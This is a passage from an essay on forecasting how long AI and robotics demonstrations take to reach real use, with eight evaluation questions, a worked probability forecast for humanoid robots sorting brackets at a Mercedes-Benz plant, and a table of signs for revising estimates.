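These forecasters disagree less than their median dates suggest. If one gives an early arrival a 20% chance and another gives it 50%, their medians can be a decade apart, because the median falls early only when the early arrival has at least a 50% chance. For planning, the probabilities are more useful than the medians.

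### Eight questions

A forecaster should first define the event being forecast by stating who will use the ability, where, and with how much supervision. The forecaster can then use eight questions to connect the demonstration to that event.

A forecaster should ask what the demonstrators simplified. For example, the puzzles in ARC-AGI-3 change only when the player moves, so a model can take any amount of time to choose a move, whereas conditions in a warehouse keep changing while a system decides what to do.

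**How many attempts did the team make?** The number has to include attempts the team did not show, and they should have decided before starting which attempts would count.

**Who checked the result?** ARC Prize ran its own tests of Astra, which are much better evidence than a company's tests of its own model. But Constantin notes that ARC Prize revised five metrics after the launch. A customer who pays for a second year is stronger evidence than either kind of test.

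A forecaster should work out what each success cost by dividing total spending, including failed attempts and the wages of people who check the results, by the number of good results. This cost can fall fast. The adapted run of Astra cost about $19,000 and the standard one $26,000. Three months later, *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reported a score of 75.56 from a freely available model running for nine hours on a single graphics card. Nobody could have done this in March at any price, although the scores aren't directly comparable because Frieder's system faced a different set of puzzles and had a lot of engineering behind it.

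How reliable an automated system must be in use depends on how much harm an unnoticed failure does and on whether failures happen at the same time. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out the traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals, but so many of them asked remote staff for confirmation at once that replies were delayed and stationary cars blocked junctions. A forecaster could not have foreseen this from the average number of requests per mile.

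To estimate how quickly a failure rate is halving, a forecaster needs two results from the same test under the same conditions. On the standard setup of ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI's failure rate fell from 37.3% to 29.7% between September and November, a halving time of about six months. Comparing September's score on the standard setup with November's on the adapted one would make the failures seem to vanish in two months.

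**Which complements are missing?** Some come from other industries. Brooks (2025), in *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale*, points out that smartphones made cameras and motion sensors cheap, and electric scooters did the same for motors and batteries. Others, such as a map of each city or a written description of each office job, need someone to make them.

**Does anyone have to approve it?** If so, the forecaster should ask whether the approval process can start before the machine is ready.

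### A worked forecast

Google DeepMind's November 2026 test at Mercedes-Benz, in which a humanoid robot sorted metal brackets with 96% success, is a good example because the company left out so much. The task is to forecast how long after the test a car plant will use humanoid robots to sort parts on ordinary shifts, with nobody assigned to watch them.

The test covered only one type of task, in prepared bins, and Google DeepMind reported its own result without giving a cost. The forecast assumes that a plant would accept one mistake per thousand brackets, and that the cost per bracket will fall below a worker's wage by the time the robot is that reliable. Every figure in the table is an assumption, and the percentages are the chances given to each case.

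| Delay | Fast | Middle | Slow | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting mistakes from 4% to 0.1% | 16 months (30%) | 32 months (40%) | 64 months (30%) | 5.3 halvings, at 3, 6 or 12 months each |
| Safety approval | 12 months (40%) | 24 months (40%) | 48 months (20%) | A two-legged robot can fall on people |
| Robots, repair staff and changes to the line | 12 months (50%) | 24 months (40%) | 36 months (10%) | The plant can prepare while the robot improves |
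| Supervised running before staff leave | 6 months (50%) | 12 months (50%) | – | This can start only when the rest is finished |

The first three delays overlap, so supervised running can start once the last of them ends. If they are independent, the chance that all three end within 32 months is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 50%. Supervised running then adds six to twelve months. A robot that takes ten seconds per pick would make 3,000 picks in little more than a shift, which is enough for a first check of the failure rate, but the longer period is needed to cover unusual parts, new staff, night shifts and breakdowns.

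The four delays overlap, so the average total is 51 months, not the 89 that adding them end to end would give. Ignoring the overlap is probably the easiest large error to make in such a forecast.

The forecast also assumes a 20% chance that humanoids won't do this job by March 2033, for example because an ordinary robot arm does it more cheaply or because the method stalls. It assumes a 25% chance that the 96% success rate was measured on whole containers of ten brackets. If so, the robot already makes only about four mistakes per thousand brackets and needs two more halvings of its error rate instead of 5.3.

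| By November of | If 96% is per bracket | If 96% is per container | Combined forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 2% | 11% | 5% |
| 2029 | 17% | 58% | 27% |
| 2030 | 45% | 64% | 50% |
| 2031 | 56% | 80% | 62% |
| By March 2033 | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The median forecast is four years after the demonstration. It would be three years if the success rate was measured per container and four and a half if it was measured per bracket, so one sentence from Google DeepMind about which it counted would help a forecaster more than another video.

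A reader who agrees with Erdil about laundry-folding robots should put more weight on the fast case for reliability. Brooks would put less weight on it, since he expects robot hands to remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036, although picking up brackets requires less dexterity than most household jobs. Neither change affects the other rows of the table. If a perfect model appeared tomorrow and those rows stayed the same, the chance of use by November 2028 would be only 16%.

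The calculation uses only three cases per delay, which is crude, and it treats the delays as independent, although a plant that sees fast progress will prepare sooner. But anyone who disagrees with a number can replace it and work out the new result in a few minutes.

### One ability, three different lags

The same demonstration can imply quite different dates for economic change, misuse and faster AI research.

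Economic change has the longest lag because it requires everything in the worked example and then the spread from one plant to thousands. In the largest survey of AI researchers, Sarma and colleagues report a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and of 2116 for the full automation of labour. Part of this 69-year gap comes from the wording of the questions, which can move answers by ten to fifteen years. The rest is hard to explain unless the researchers expect use to lag far behind ability.

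For misuse, the forecaster can ignore most of the table, since an attacker needs neither a permit nor a reliable product. The remaining delay is the time until attackers can get the ability. If companies guard their best models, that delay lasts until a freely available model catches up, and Frieder's result suggests that this may take months. Precautions against misuse therefore have to be based on what models can do. Sarma and colleagues also recommend this, and suggest that policies for workers can wait for observed changes in jobs and productivity.

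AI research has the shortest path to use, because the developers are also the customers. Anthropic and OpenAI can give a new model to their own staff before release, and their researchers already have the computers, code and tests. According to Patel, the heaviest tenth of AI users among OpenAI's researchers went from using about $1,000 of coding agents a day at the start of the summer of 2026 to over $7,000 by the end of August. Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" more than 26% of its AI research work, up from under 1% in February. Both figures measure use, and METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace comes closest to measuring impact. Computing power is the complement most likely to run short, so Erdil's question about fixed computing power matters a great deal.

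### When to change the estimate

| Shorten the estimate if | Lengthen it if |
|---|---|
| Developers publish results from thousands of unselected attempts | Developers publish only new films |
| Customers renew or expand a trial | A trial ends with praise but no order |
| Human help per task falls as use grows | Human help per task stays the same |
| A second site takes far less preparation than the first | Every site takes as much preparation as the first |
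| Engineers keep seeing the same kinds of failure | Engineers keep finding new kinds |
| Regulators or insurers publish what they would accept | Nobody has decided who pays for a mistake |
| The next version uses the same method | Developers start again with a different method |

A second measurement under the same conditions can change a forecast more than any new demonstration. Suppose the robot at Mercedes-Benz dropped or misplaced 4% of brackets in November 2026 and 1% in a repeat test on the same line in May 2027. The error rate would have halved twice in six months. If that pace held, the chance of use by November 2029, on the per-bracket reading, would rise from 17% to 58%. If the rate in the repeat test were 3% instead, the same arithmetic would move the date of use to late 2033 at the earliest.
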